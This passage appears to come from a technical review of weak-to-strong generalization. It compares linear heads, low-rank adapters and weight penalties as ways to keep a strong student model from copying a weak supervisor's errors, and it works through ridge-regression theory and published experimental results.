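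Their image experiment, in which AlexNet's two students reached PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42, also trained only heads, for both the students and the ceilings. The features came from DINO, a method that trains image models without labels. The researchers trained the students' heads on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images and tested them on another 10,000.

The experiment was meant to rule out one explanation of the language results, that the students' pretraining data had already included similar questions and answers. DINO models are pretrained without class labels, so the linear heads drew out knowledge that was only implicit in the features. The experiment had no fully fine-tuned student for comparison, so it can't show whether freezing the layers helped or hurt.

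Later work on images has continued to use heads. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) uses two basic methods to train CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text. One trains a head, and the other, prompt tuning, adjusts a few input vectors and leaves the model itself unchanged. The supervisors are smaller image classifiers, and the student learns from their raw scores for each class.

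*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of what a head inherits. It studies the errors a supervisor makes because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels. Once the supervisor is trained, these errors are fixed for each input, but they can still act like random noise for a student with different features. In the paper's example, the supervisor recognises a car's brand by the shape of the body, while the student's features capture the logo, so the supervisor's mistakes about shape are unrelated to those features.

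For linear heads with almost no penalty and normally distributed features, the fraction of this error that remains in the student is

[o + (d_s / N)(d_w − o)] / d_w

Here d_w and d_s are the numbers of feature directions that the supervisor and the student effectively use, *o* measures the overlap between them, and *N* is the number of weak labels. More weak labels reduce the error outside the overlap but not the error inside it. One of the paper's artificial tasks has d_w = 200 and d_s = 100. With 10,000 weak labels, an overlap of 10 leaves about 6% of the supervisor's error in the student, and an overlap of 90 leaves about 46%.

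In simulations of this task, the researchers also compared the weakly supervised student with a head trained on the student's features directly from the supervisor's small labelled set. With the small overlap and enough weak labels, the student could beat this directly trained head. With the large overlap, it lost to that head but still beat its supervisor. When the original labels had little noise, the student sometimes failed to beat even the supervisor. Anyone who has the supervisor's training data should therefore also try training the head on it directly.

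Dong and colleagues also tested heads on a real task, estimating age from about 20,000 photographs of faces. The student was a head on CLIP features, and the five supervisors were heads on ResNets of different sizes. The student's PGR was closely related to the overlap and to the number of directions each model used. Every model had a linear head, as in Xue and colleagues' experiments on molecules and moral judgments, so the results help in choosing a supervisor for a head but don't show whether a head copies its supervisor less than a fine-tuned student would.

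In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints, copies saved at different points in pretraining, from two open families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. Only the later checkpoints improved on their supervisors. Success correlated with how well a model represented the relevant concepts as linear directions in its activations. A linear head needs concepts in that form, so the result hints at when a head might be enough. But many abilities improve during pretraining, so the correlation doesn't show that the linear form causes the success.

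### Probes on Llama 3 8B

EleutherAI's experiments in 2024 are the most direct test of heads against a less restricted student. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 with about 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was Llama 3 with 8 billion. The team trained two kinds of probe on the activations at layer 16 of the student's 32 layers. One was a logistic regression with an L2 penalty of 0.01. The other was a nearest-neighbour probe, which has no weights. It finds the 50 training examples whose activations are most similar to those of a new input and predicts from their weak labels. A larger penalty or more neighbours makes the predictions smoother, which limits how closely the probe can follow individual labels.

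Both probes did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training on many datasets, sometimes with extremely low PGRs, although they occasionally did better. Varying the penalty, the number of neighbours and the layer produced no clearly better combination. When logistic regression worked, it did best with a penalty of around 0.01. With more than 50 neighbours, accuracy improved gradually on some datasets but declined steadily on most. The middle layers seemed slightly better than early or late ones.

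These results are evidence against linear heads as a general remedy, but they don't compare a limited student with an unlimited one. EleutherAI's "ordinary" training used a rank-8 adapter, which is itself a capacity limit, and usually the confidence loss as well. The results show only that, for this pair of models, a looser limit did better than a much tighter one. The PGRs also don't show why the probes did badly. The ceiling in EleutherAI's set-up was an adapter-trained model, so a probe could score poorly either because it copied the supervisor or because the layer's activations didn't represent the task linearly. Comparing it with a probe trained on correct labels would distinguish between these explanations.

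The team also tried using the probes to clean the weak labels before training the student. In one version, they removed the 10% of examples on which the probe disagreed most with the supervisor. In another, they replaced all the weak labels with the probe's predictions. They hoped to rely more on the strong model's own tendencies, but both versions did worse than ordinary training.

One possible reason is that the head copies some of the supervisor's errors. When it has learned an error, its predictions match the wrong labels, so filtering out disagreements keeps those labels. Relabelling with the head's predictions repeats the error and adds any mistakes of the head's own. Cleaning can therefore remove only errors the head did not learn, and it may also discard correct labels on questions the head gets wrong.

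### Training the head first and the whole model afterwards

Training a linear head can also be the first stage of fine-tuning the whole model. In LP-FT ("linear probing, then fine-tuning"), the user trains a head on the frozen features, then trains all the layers together with it. Kumar and colleagues proposed this in 2022 because fine-tuning can damage useful pretrained features. If the head starts out untrained, its early errors cause large changes in the layers below before it has learned to use their existing features. Training the head first leaves less error to correct, so the layers should change less.

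Burns and colleagues tried LP-FT for the same reason, but it brought no gain. It may have had less to fix because, on the language tasks, their ordinary fine-tuning already started the head from the model's existing output weights for the tokens "0" and "1" instead of from random numbers. The layers therefore never had to adapt to an entirely arbitrary head.

There is also less reason to expect LP-FT to keep out a supervisor's errors than to preserve features. The second stage no longer restricts training to the head, so the model can lower its loss on the weak labels by copying the supervisor's errors. The head may also have already learned the errors that a linear head can reproduce, and fine-tuning would then start from a model that makes them.

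## Training low-rank adapters

LP-FT restricts the student only in its first stage. Training a low-rank adapter restricts the student throughout, but unlike training a linear head, it changes what the student's inner layers compute. Many people already train adapters because doing so takes much less memory than full fine-tuning. If a low rank also kept the student from learning its supervisor's errors, they would get that benefit without changing their method.

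### How an adapter changes a layer

A layer multiplies its input, a list of *k* numbers, by a *d* × *k* weight matrix W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ as it is and adds a trainable update:

W = W₀ + s·BA

B has *d* rows and *r* columns, A has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *s* is a fixed scaling factor. For each input, A computes *r* weighted sums, and each sum sets how far B moves the output along one direction. At rank 1, there is one sum and one direction. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the student is initially identical to the pretrained model.

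For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-*r* adapter has *r* × (4,096 + 4,096) trainable numbers. These are not all independent, since doubling B and halving A, for example, leaves their product unchanged. Allowing for this kind of redundancy, the update to a *d* × *k* matrix has *r*(*d* + *k* − *r*) degrees of freedom, or independent ways to vary.

| Rank | Trainable numbers | Share of the full matrix | Degrees of freedom |
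|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% | 8,191 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.4% | 65,472 |
| 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% | 520,192 |
| 2,048 | 16,777,216 | 100% | 12,582,912 |
| 4,096 | 33,554,432 | 200% | 16,777,216 |

At rank 2,048 the adapter has as many trainable numbers as the matrix itself, but it still can't represent every possible change to the matrix. Representing every change takes rank 4,096 and twice as many numbers. These counts are for a single matrix. A model with 32 layers and adapters on two matrices in each layer has about 4.2 million trainable numbers at rank 8.

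The scaling factor is usually written α/r, where the user chooses α. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* that dividing by the rank makes the size of the update depend mainly on α. They also cite experiments that favour α = 2r, which makes the scaling factor 2 at every rank, because training with a constant α may settle on a low-rank solution even when r is large.

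An adapter also changes the path of training. Because B starts at zero, changing A has no effect at first, so the first step moves only B. With plain gradient descent, this step changes the full matrix by an amount proportional to −G·AᵀA, where G is the gradient that full fine-tuning would follow. The student therefore starts by following the full gradient only along *r* random directions, which shift as A begins to change.

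### The case that adapters resist wrong labels

Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, makes the most explicit theoretical case for adapters. The argument begins with a bound on memorisation. Each label imposes at least one condition on the model's output, and a rank-*r* update to one d × k matrix has r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom. If there are more labels than that, no update can fit some of the possible labellings. Steele concludes that an adapter with too little capacity to fit the wrong labels will fit the dominant correct pattern instead.

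The next step asks which rank is best. Let *n* be the number of labels and η the share of them that are wrong. For squared loss, Steele splits the expected error into three terms:

error ≈ C₁·r^(−2β) + C₂·rd/n + C₂·η·rd/n

The bias term, C₁·r^(−2β), is the part of the truth that a rank-*r* update can't express. It shrinks as the rank rises, at a speed set by the smoothness exponent β. The variance term, C₂·rd/n, comes from learning from a limited sample, and the noise term, C₂·η·rd/n, from memorising wrong labels. Both grow with the rank. Setting the slope of the sum to zero gives the best rank:

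best r = C·(n / (d(1 + η)))^(1/(2β + 1))

The best rank rises with the number of labels and falls as more of them are wrong.

In Steele's analysis, the student learns shared patterns before it memorises individual errors, as in the experiments of Arpit and colleagues. This happens because correct labels push the weights in the same few directions, while randomly wrong labels push them in many different ones. A lower rank lengthens the phase before memorisation. This part of the theory assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values.

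The main experiments train adapters on DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort news articles from the AG News dataset by topic. Steele replaced up to 60% of the labels at random and tried ranks from 2 to 64. With no wrong labels, every rank fitted more than 99% of the training data. With many wrong labels, ranks 2 and 4 could not fit them all, while ranks 32 and 64 fitted close to 100% of the training data even when 40% of the labels were wrong. At 30% label noise, the best rank was about 8.

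Steele then used the difference between ranks to find wrong labels. The method trains one adapter at rank 4 and another at rank 16, and flags the examples whose labels the larger adapter fits much better. At 30% noise on AG News, about 91% of the flagged labels were wrong, and the method found about 91% of all the wrong labels. It worked less well on film reviews and much less well on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It also didn't improve the final classifier's accuracy on AG News, which was 91.46%, compared with 91.53% for a single run of ordinary training. None of the experiments includes a fully fine-tuned model, so they show that low ranks memorise less than high ranks, but not that adapters beat full fine-tuning on noisy labels.

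### How much of this applies to a weak supervisor

The memorisation bound rarely applies to weak-to-strong training at realistic sizes. Suppose there are 10,000 weak labels. A rank-1 adapter on a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8,191 degrees of freedom, and large language models have hundreds of matrices. Adapters on just 64 of them have about 524,000 in total, roughly fifty times the number of labels. This count is rough because updates in different layers interact. The adapters may still fail to memorise the labels for other reasons, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will fail.

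The bound applies more readily in Steele's own setting. DistilBERT has six layers with matrices of 768 × 768. With adapters on two matrices per layer, the same count gives about 37,000 degrees of freedom at rank 2, 74,000 at rank 4 and 147,000 at rank 8. The full AG News training set has 120,000 articles, so the bound would apply at ranks 2 and 4, which are also the ranks at which the model failed to memorise the labels. A large student trained on a few thousand weak labels has more degrees of freedom than labels, so the bound would not apply.

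Steele notes two further limits of the bound. It shows that some labellings are impossible, but not that the labels at hand are among them. It also counts exact outputs, which are harder to fit than class labels.

The formula for the best rank also gives little practical guidance. With β = 1, raising the noise from 0 to 40% multiplies the best rank by (1/1.4)^(1/3), a fall of about 11%, for instance from 8 to about 7. With β = 2, it falls by about 6%. Steele considers values of β between 1 and 2 common. People usually try ranks of 4, 8, 16 and so on, so the predicted change is much smaller than the gap between the ranks they try. The formula contains an unknown constant, so it predicts how the best rank changes but not what it is.

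The larger problem is that the theory concerns arbitrary errors, while a supervisor's systematic error may be a low-rank change. For example, the previous section described a student whose features record the correct answer (+1 for yes, −1 for no) and the prompt's length (1 if long, 0 if short). A linear head on these features could copy the supervisor that says "yes" to every long prompt, but not the one that reverses the answer on every long prompt.

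A rank-1 adapter can copy that reversal. It gives one hidden unit new input weights, so that the unit computes answer + length − 1 and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. (This assumes that the unit can also subtract a constant.) The unit then outputs 1 only when the prompt is long and the correct answer is "yes". A head on top can use the score

answer + 2·length − 4·unit

This score has the right sign for every short prompt and the wrong sign for every long one. Changing the input weights of one unit is a rank-1 update because it changes only one row of the weight matrix. Even a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, can therefore learn an error that a linear head does not learn.

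This supervisor gets 30% of the labels wrong. Memorising the same number of random flips could require thousands of degrees of freedom. Lowering the rank makes scattered errors harder to fit, but the student may still be able to learn a simple pattern of errors. Steele's noise term also shrinks as the number of labels grows, while more labels only help a student learn a systematic error. A formula for weak supervision would need another term, one that doesn't shrink with more labels, for the part of the supervisor's error that a rank-*r* change can express. If a rank-1 change can express the whole error, that term would already be at its full size at the lowest possible rank.

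The method for finding wrong labels has the same limitation. If both adapters learn the supervisor's mistake, they fit the wrong labels equally well and the comparison doesn't flag them. Steele tested only randomly flipped labels and left errors that depend on the input to future work.

Burns and colleagues tested adapters on labels from real weak models. They gave each layer a low-rank update and found no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning at any rank they tried. They call these experiments preliminary and report neither the ranks nor the accuracies, so a well-tuned rank might have given a small gain. The result fits the idea that a low-rank update was enough to learn the supervisors' errors. It also fits their observation that the students were bad at imitating weak labels even without adapters, so the adapters had little imitation to prevent.

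In a related trial, they added random noise to the weak labels. The students then imitated their supervisors less closely, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate. A low rank can even make the problem worse. In some experiments from 2026, covered later, hidden biases passed more strongly to students with low-rank adapters.

### Intrinsic dimension

Another argument for adapters is that a pretrained model has to change little to learn a task. The task's intrinsic dimension is, roughly, the smallest number of directions in which training must be able to change the weights for the model to do well. Researchers measure it by training only within a random subspace of the weights and enlarging that subspace until the model performs nearly as well as after full fine-tuning. In 2021 Aghajanyan and colleagues found that language models need surprisingly few dimensions, and that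 good pretraining tends to lower the number. LoRA rests on a similar hypothesis, that the weight changes made in fine-tuning have a low rank.

However, an adapter's rank is different from a task's intrinsic dimension. A rank-8 adapter on 64 large matrices still has about four million degrees of freedom, far more than are needed to learn a task with a low intrinsic dimension. Such an adapter saves memory but may hardly restrict what the student can learn about the task.

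In the formula by Dong and colleagues from the previous section, a model's intrinsic dimension is the number of directions it effectively uses. A student therefore inherits little of the supervisor's variance if it needs few dimensions and they overlap little with the supervisor's. This variance is the part of the supervisor's error that would change if the supervisor had learned from a different sample of noisy labels.

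They prove this for linear heads and argue that it extends to fine-tuning as long as the weights move only slightly. The model's output then changes almost linearly with the weights, so fine-tuning is like training a linear head whose features are the slopes of the output with respect to every trainable weight.

By this reasoning, a lower rank gives the student fewer such features, but the effect depends on which ones it removes. In the previous section's example with 10,000 weak labels, the supervisor uses 200 dimensions, the student uses 100, and the overlap is 10, so the student inherits about 6% of the supervisor's variance. If a lower rank halves both the student's dimensions and the overlap, that share falls to about 3%. If it halves only the student's dimensions, the share is still about 5.5%. The rank sets how many directions an adapter may use, but the training data and random initialization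 determine which ones it uses. Lowering the rank may also remove directions that helped represent the correct answer.

The experiments by Dong and colleagues support the focus on variance, although they used only linear heads and so don't test adapters directly. The student's PGR rose when the researchers added random noise to the age labels on their training photographs of faces, and fell when they gave the supervisor more labelled photographs, which reduces its variance. A mistake that every supervisor of the same kind would make, whatever sample it was trained on, is bias rather than variance, and a smaller overlap in this formula doesn't protect the student from it.

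### Rank and label noise in larger sweeps

In double descent, a model's test error rises to a peak at about the size where the model can first fit every training label, then falls again as the model grows. This pattern is common, and it suggests that once an adapter can memorise its labels, raising the rank further might reduce test error. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (Ma, 2026) tests this with noisy labels and compares each rank with "dense" training, which changes the same matrices without a rank limit.

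The main student is DeiT-Tiny, a small image classifier. Ma trained it on 5,000 images from 100 classes after replacing 20% of the labels at random, and measured the cross-entropy loss on correctly labelled test images. Training a linear head alone gave a loss of 1.71. A rank-1 adapter had the lowest loss, 1.57, compared with about 1.98 for dense training. At higher ranks, the loss climbed steeply as the adapters became able to fit the wrong labels, peaked at 2.10 at rank 64, and then fell slowly. The adapter first came close to dense training at rank 576, when it had four times as many trainable weights as the matrices it adapted.

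Rank 1 remained best at every noise rate from 10% to 60%, and the loss rose more steeply with rank as the noise increased. This agrees with Steele that low ranks are safer with random errors, although the best rank was already 1 and could not fall any further. With labels from human annotators, about 40% of which were wrong, the loss also rose with rank, from 1.74 at rank 1 to 2.41 at rank 64. This is the most encouraging result for adapters here, because people tend to confuse similar classes, which makes part of their error systematic. But Ma did not measure error agreement, so it is unclear whether the rank-1 student avoided those systematic errors or only the random ones.

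The results were different for a large language model, Qwen2.5-7B. Ma trained it on 5,000 AG News articles with 20% of the labels replaced. A student that ignored all the wrong labels would match 80% of the training labels.

| What training changes | Training labels matched | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head only | 80.3% | 85.4% | 0.494 |
| Rank 1 | 80.7% | 85.8% | 0.483 |
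| Rank 8 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 0.502 |
| Rank 64 | 100% | 83.0% | 0.538 |
| Rank 1,792 | 100% | 87.8% | 0.438 |
| Rank 3,584 | 100% | 87.7% | 0.455 |
| Dense training | 100% | 87.2% | 0.422 |

Rank 1 was the best of the small ranks, but dense training had a lower loss than every adapter, even though it fitted all the wrong labels. As in Wu and Sahai's theory, memorising random errors did not necessarily lead the model to repeat them on new inputs. Someone who compared only ranks 1, 8 and 64 would conclude that a tighter limit is better and miss the models that did best. Dense training changed only the attention matrices of the last six layers, so most of the model stayed frozen.

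The best rank also varies between sweeps on the same dataset. With GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, Ma found the lowest loss at rank 8, which is close to Steele's result with DistilBERT. All of these AG News sweeps flipped labels at random, so none of them shows how rank affects a student's tendency to copy a weak model's errors.

The chosen rank is also a poor predictor of the update that training produces. Ma measured the stable rank, which counts the directions in an update but gives little weight to weak ones. For Qwen2.5-7B it was only 3.1 at a nominal rank of 3,584, compared with 15 for dense training. In another experiment, on DeiT-Tiny, Ma froze A at a size where the adapter could express every change to the matrix. Making A stretch some directions five times as much as others raised the loss by 0.065, although the student could still reach the same functions. A low-rank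 adapter therefore restricts the functions the student can reach, and an adapter of any rank also affects which function training finds, as a weight penalty does.

### Tuning the learning rate at each rank

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can make one rank look better than another. A student that learns too slowly copies fewer of the wrong labels because it hasn't fitted them yet. If every rank is trained at the same learning rate, an effect of undertraining may therefore look like an effect of rank. In more than 3,000 experiments, He and colleagues found LoRA more sensitive to the learning rate than to the other settings they varied.

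Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, derive how the best learning rate depends on the rank *r* when A starts random and B starts at zero. If the scaling factor *s* is 1, the best rate is proportional to 1/√r, so quadrupling the rank halves the best rate. Roughly, this is because the update is a sum of *r* products of a change in B and a change in A. Both changes are proportional to the learning rate, so the total grows with *r* times the rate squared. If *s* is 1/r, the rank cancels out and the best rate is the same at every rank, although the range of rates that work can be narrower in practice.

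How the best learning rate changes with rank therefore depends on how α is set. Steele kept α at 16, which makes the scaling factor *s* proportional to 1/r, so using a single learning rate at different ranks was reasonable. With α = 2r, *s* is constant and the best learning rate should fall as the rank rises. If 2 × 10⁻⁴ works best at rank 4, a sensible first guess for rank 64 is 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Such a rule gives only a starting point. Using a scaling factor of 1, Ma found that the best learning rate for DeiT-Tiny was 2 × 10⁻³ at rank 128 and 5 × 10⁻⁴ at rank 576. The rate fell by a factor of four, while the formula predicts a factor of about two. On DeiT-Small, a larger image model, dense training reached a test loss 0.07 lower than rank 1 when both used the same rate, but rank 1's loss was 0.03 lower when each used its own best rate.

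Training length has a similar effect. Doubling it on DeiT-Tiny moved the worst rank from 64 to 32, because smaller adapters then had time to memorise the wrong labels. When Ma chose the learning rate, weight decay and stopping point separately for each rank, the rise in loss from the best rank to the worst shrank from 0.53 to 0.16, and rank 8 was only 0.02 worse than rank 1. In every chosen run, training stopped before the student had fitted all the noisy labels. Early stopping thus provided most of the apparent benefit of low rank, but choosing the settings required 1,000 correctly labelled images.

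A fair comparison also needs runs on new seeds after the learning-rate search. With three random seeds, Ma found that DeiT-Tiny at rank 128 matched dense training when each used its best learning rate. On ten new seeds, the adapter was worse in nine, by an average of 0.06. The search had selected a learning rate that happened to suit the first three seeds.

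## Penalising the size of the weights

A weight penalty rules out no function, so how far it restrains copying depends on where it pulls the weights and how hard.

### Where the penalty pulls

Let η be the learning rate, λ the strength of the penalty and g the direction of the ordinary training step. Weight decay in its usual form changes a weight matrix W at each step by the rule

W ← W − ηg − ηλW

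Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same small fraction at each step. With plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, rescales each weight's gradient separately, which would distort a penalty placed inside the loss. Its variant AdamW therefore applies the decay directly to the weights.

Decaying weights towards zero keeps a linear head close to its starting point if the head starts at zero. In full fine-tuning it does not, because the weights start at their pretrained values. Suppose a pretrained weight is 1.00 and training on the weak labels has moved it to 1.02. Decay that removes 1% brings it to about 1.01, which undoes half of the change. If training had moved it to 0.98, the same decay would take it to about 0.97, further from where it began. Decay also shrinks weights that the weak labels never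 affected, so it can gradually erase what the model learned in pretraining.

A distance penalty pulls the weights back to their pretrained values W₀ instead:

W ← W − ηg − ηλ(W − W₀)

Penalising W − W₀ moves both 1.02 and 0.98 back towards 1.00. This suits the aim of weak-to-strong training better, because W − W₀ is the change that the weak labels have made to the weights. It requires keeping a second copy of the weights in memory.

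With a low-rank adapter, decay acts on the two thin matrices:

B ← B − ηg_B − ηλB

A ← A − ηg_A − ηλA

The original weights stay fixed, so shrinking the factors moves the student back towards the pretrained model, and the product BA shrinks about twice as fast as either factor. This decay also favours a low rank. Suppose an update of size u in one direction is the product of two numbers, a and b. The smallest value of the penalty (a² + b²)/2 is then |u|, whereas a penalty on the update itself would be u²/2. For u = 0.1, the two penalties are 0.1 and 0.005. Decaying the factors therefore penalises small components of the update relatively heavily and tends to remove them.

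### How weak the usual settings are

With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, weight decay shrinks each weight by one ten-millionth per step, or about 0.01% over 1,000 steps. If the learning rate falls steadily to zero during the run, as is common, the weights shrink by half as much. Adapters usually have higher learning rates, but even at a rate of 0.0002, each factor shrinks by only 0.2% over the same number of steps.

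The training steps change the weights far more than weight decay does. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 1,000 steps in the same direction move it by about 0.01. Over the same run, decay shrinks a weight of 0.02 by 0.000002.

To shrink the weights by 10% in 1,000 steps at this learning rate, the decay would have to be about 10.5, a thousand times the usual value. Raising the decay from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the shrinkage only to 0.1%. The penalty's effect builds up over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, which is ten million at the usual decay of 0.01. Theorems about ridge regression describe the end of training, when the penalty and the data have reached a balance, but a short fine-tuning run with ordinary settings ends long before that.

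### The null results on language models

Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay and dropout to keep students from imitating the weak labels, and found no significant improvement. They don't report the strengths they tried, so it is unclear whether the decay was strong enough to constrain the students.

Dropout sets a random share p of a layer's activations to zero at every training step and scales up the rest to compensate. In linear regression with squared loss, this has the same average effect as adding the penalty

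p/(1 − p) · Σ w_j² · (mean square of feature j)

Dropout therefore discourages a student from relying on any single strong feature, whereas ridge penalises weights of the same size equally, whether the feature is strong or faint. If only one feature records the supervisor's mistake, or the correct answer, dropout penalises the student for relying on that feature. If twenty features record it, the student can spread its weight over them with little penalty.

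Averaging the weights during training didn't help either. Burns and colleagues used a running average weighted towards the most recent steps, because earlier work had found that averaging can improve performance on unfamiliar data. Averaging smooths out whatever varies from step to step, but a systematic error that the student has learned and kept is in all the recent weights, so it remains in their average.

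As with adapters, the students may have imitated their supervisors too little for regularisation to make much difference. The theory of ridge regression is more specific about when a penalty can help.

### When a ridge student can beat its supervisor

Moniri and Hassani analyse the simplest case, in which the supervisor and the student are both linear models with the same *d* features, which are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The *d* true weights, β, are random and scaled to have a squared length of about 1. The supervisor learns from n_t examples, with random noise of variance σ² added to the correct answers, under a ridge penalty λ_t. It then labels n_s fresh inputs, and the student learns from these under its own ridge penalty λ_s. Each penalty is added to the average squared error.

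The formulas hold when *d*, n_t and n_s are all large and the ratios γ_t = d/n_t and γ_s = d/n_s are fixed. All errors below are excess errors, which leave out the noise that no model can predict. A model that always answers 0 has an excess error of 1.

The best penalty for the supervisor is

λ* = σ² · d/n_t

The best ridge penalty, λ*, increases with label noise and decreases with the number of labels. By the main theorem, a ridge student can beat its supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty, λ_t, is below λ*, whatever the student's own penalty, λ_s.

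The reason becomes visible when the error formula is written in terms of what ridge does to each direction. Where the student's inputs have variance *v*, ridge loses a share λ_s/(v + λ_s) of the supervisor's weight. Let ℓ be the average of this share over all directions and *q* the average of its square. Let *N* be the squared length of the supervisor's weights and *A* their overlap with the truth, meaning the sum of the products of corresponding weights. Then

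student's error = supervisor's error − (2ℓ − q)(N − A) + qA

The last term is the error added by shrinking the true weights. The middle term reduces the error only if *N* exceeds *A*, which means that the supervisor's weights are too long and scaling them down would bring them closer to the true ones. By Moniri and Hassani's formulas, *N* − *A* equals (λ* − λ_t) times a positive number. If the supervisor's penalty was too small (λ_t < λ*), it fitted noise that made its weights too long, and the student's penalty shortens them again. If the supervisor's penalty was too large, its weights are already too short, and the student can only shorten them further.

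If the student has more weak labels than features (γ_s below 1), it can improve on any supervisor whose penalty is too small. When the student's own penalty λ_s is small, its benefit grows in proportion to λ_s and its harm in proportion to λ_s squared, so any small enough positive penalty helps.

A student with fewer weak labels than features has more difficulty outperforming its supervisor. Even without a penalty, it learns nothing about a share 1 − 1/γ_s of the directions, and losing directions completely is an inefficient way to shrink the weights. The student can then do better than the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was far enough below its best value. One simulation by Moniri and Hassani has 500 features, 416 weak labels and 2,000 correct labels with a noise variance of 4. The best supervisor penalty is 1, and by their error formula the student can outperform the supervisor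 only if the supervisor's penalty was below about 1/3. Just below this cutoff, the student's own penalty must also be neither too small nor too large.

Moniri and Hassani's simulations, with 500 features and ten repetitions, closely match the formulas. In the conference version, they add that the results should not require normally distributed inputs, because only the averages and variances of the features matter in the limit. They leave a full treatment to later work.

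### A worked case

Suppose the noise variance is 1 and both stages have twice as many examples as features, so both ratios of features to examples are 0.5. The best penalty for the supervisor is then 0.5. If the supervisor's penalty was only 0.1, its excess error is 0.604, of which 0.569 comes from fitting noise and 0.035 from shrinking the true weights. With the best penalty, the two parts would be equal and add up to 0.414.

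For a ratio γ, the average share that ridge loses is

ℓ = [√((1 + γ + λ_s)² − 4γ) − (1 − γ + λ_s)] / (2γ)

and q = ℓ − λ_s · (slope of ℓ with respect to λ_s). At a student penalty of 0.5, ℓ is 0.414 and *q* is 0.207. The supervisor's weights have *N* = 1.307 and *A* = 0.852. The gain is therefore (0.828 − 0.207) × 0.455 = 0.283 and the cost is 0.207 × 0.852 = 0.176, which takes the student's error down to 0.497.

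Li and Cai give a decomposition that shows what this error consists of. It applies to any student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels, as they do in ridge regression with a fixed penalty. The student's error is the sum of three parts:

- the supervisor's error after the student has shrunk it
- the part of the truth that the student would lose even with correct labels
- an interaction between the two, which can be positive or negative

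| Student's penalty | Inherited error | Own shrinkage | Interaction | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.604 | 0 | 0 | 0.604 |
| 0.1 | 0.445 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.514 |
| 0.25 | 0.329 | 0.106 | 0.052 | 0.487 |
| 0.5 | 0.229 | 0.207 | 0.061 | 0.497 |
| 2 | 0.068 | 0.515 | 0.055 | 0.638 |

The student's error is lowest, at 0.486, with a penalty of about 0.29. Above about 1.6, the student does worse than its supervisor. At a penalty of 2, it copies almost none of the supervisor's error but still does worse than the supervisor, because it has also lost so much of the truth. Choosing the penalty only by how little error the student copies would therefore select the worst one in the table.

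The interaction is positive because the supervisor had already shrunk the truth a little, and the student's shrinkage adds to that. Li and Cai point out that the interaction is negative if the supervisor exaggerates the truth, because its labels then partly cancel the student's shrinkage.

A supervisor's accuracy is again a poor guide to its student's accuracy. The supervisor in the table has an error of 0.604, and a student trained on its labels can reach 0.486. A supervisor with a penalty of 2 has a lower error, 0.562, but no ridge student trained on its labels can improve on that.

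### Lower squared error without better answers

Most weak-to-strong experiments measure accuracy, and the ridge result doesn't carry over to accuracy. Suppose the task is to say whether the true value is above or below zero. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any answer. In Moniri and Hassani's setting, with unlimited weak labels, ridge gives the student its supervisor's weights divided by 1 + λ_s, because every feature has the same variance. In the worked case, the squared error could therefore fall from 0.604 to 0.445 while the student repeated all its supervisor's wrong answers.

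With a limited number of weak labels, the penalty lowers accuracy. For normally distributed inputs, the share of correct answers is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the model's weights and the true ones. The supervisor in the worked case is right 76.8% of the time. Its student is right 75.9% of the time with a penalty of 0.25 and 75.1% with a penalty of 0.5. Ridge shrinks some directions more than others because the sample of inputs is uneven, which turns the student's weights away from the supervisor's at random.

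The theorem therefore describes a correction to the size of the predictions, which is useful where size matters, such as in estimating a quantity or a probability. To correct wrong yes-or-no answers, a penalty has to act more strongly on the directions that carry the error than on those that carry the truth.

### Penalties that treat directions differently

In a second model, Moniri and Hassani give the student a weighted penalty,

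λ_s · ‖Γ⁻¹β_s‖²

where β_s is the student's list of weights. The matrix Γ makes some directions cheaper than others. In their model it makes one direction almost free and treats the rest equally. Let ζ be the correlation between the free direction and the truth, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The student's error is then the error under the ordinary penalty minus ζ² times a quantity that is never negative.

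This student can beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty. In the worked case, that supervisor has an error of 0.414. A student with a penalty of 0.5 has the following errors:

| Correlation ζ | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.536 |
| 0.5 | 0.468 |
| 0.8 | 0.361 |
| 1 | 0.263 |

At this penalty, the student breaks even at a correlation of about 0.67. Accuracy improves too, because the penalty now changes the direction of the weights. At a correlation of 0.8, the student's accuracy is 81.3%, compared with the supervisor's 77.7%.

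Moniri and Hassani show that a weighted penalty is the same as an ordinary penalty on a linear head whose input features have passed through Γ. If pretraining has made a feature large, the head needs only a small weight to use it, so the penalty hardly affects that feature. Ordinary weight decay on a head therefore already favours the features that pretraining has made large.

For example, suppose the truth is one feature with variance 1, and the supervisor's answer adds an error of 1.2 times an independent second feature with variance 0.25. If both features are normally distributed, the supervisor gets the sign right 82.8% of the time. With unlimited weak labels and a penalty of 1, the student keeps half the weight on the first feature and a fifth of the weight on the second, and its accuracy rises to 92.5%. This gain depends on the first feature having the larger variance; if the second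 did, the penalty would shrink the weight on the truth more than the weight on the error.

### Random-feature networks and the limit on improvement

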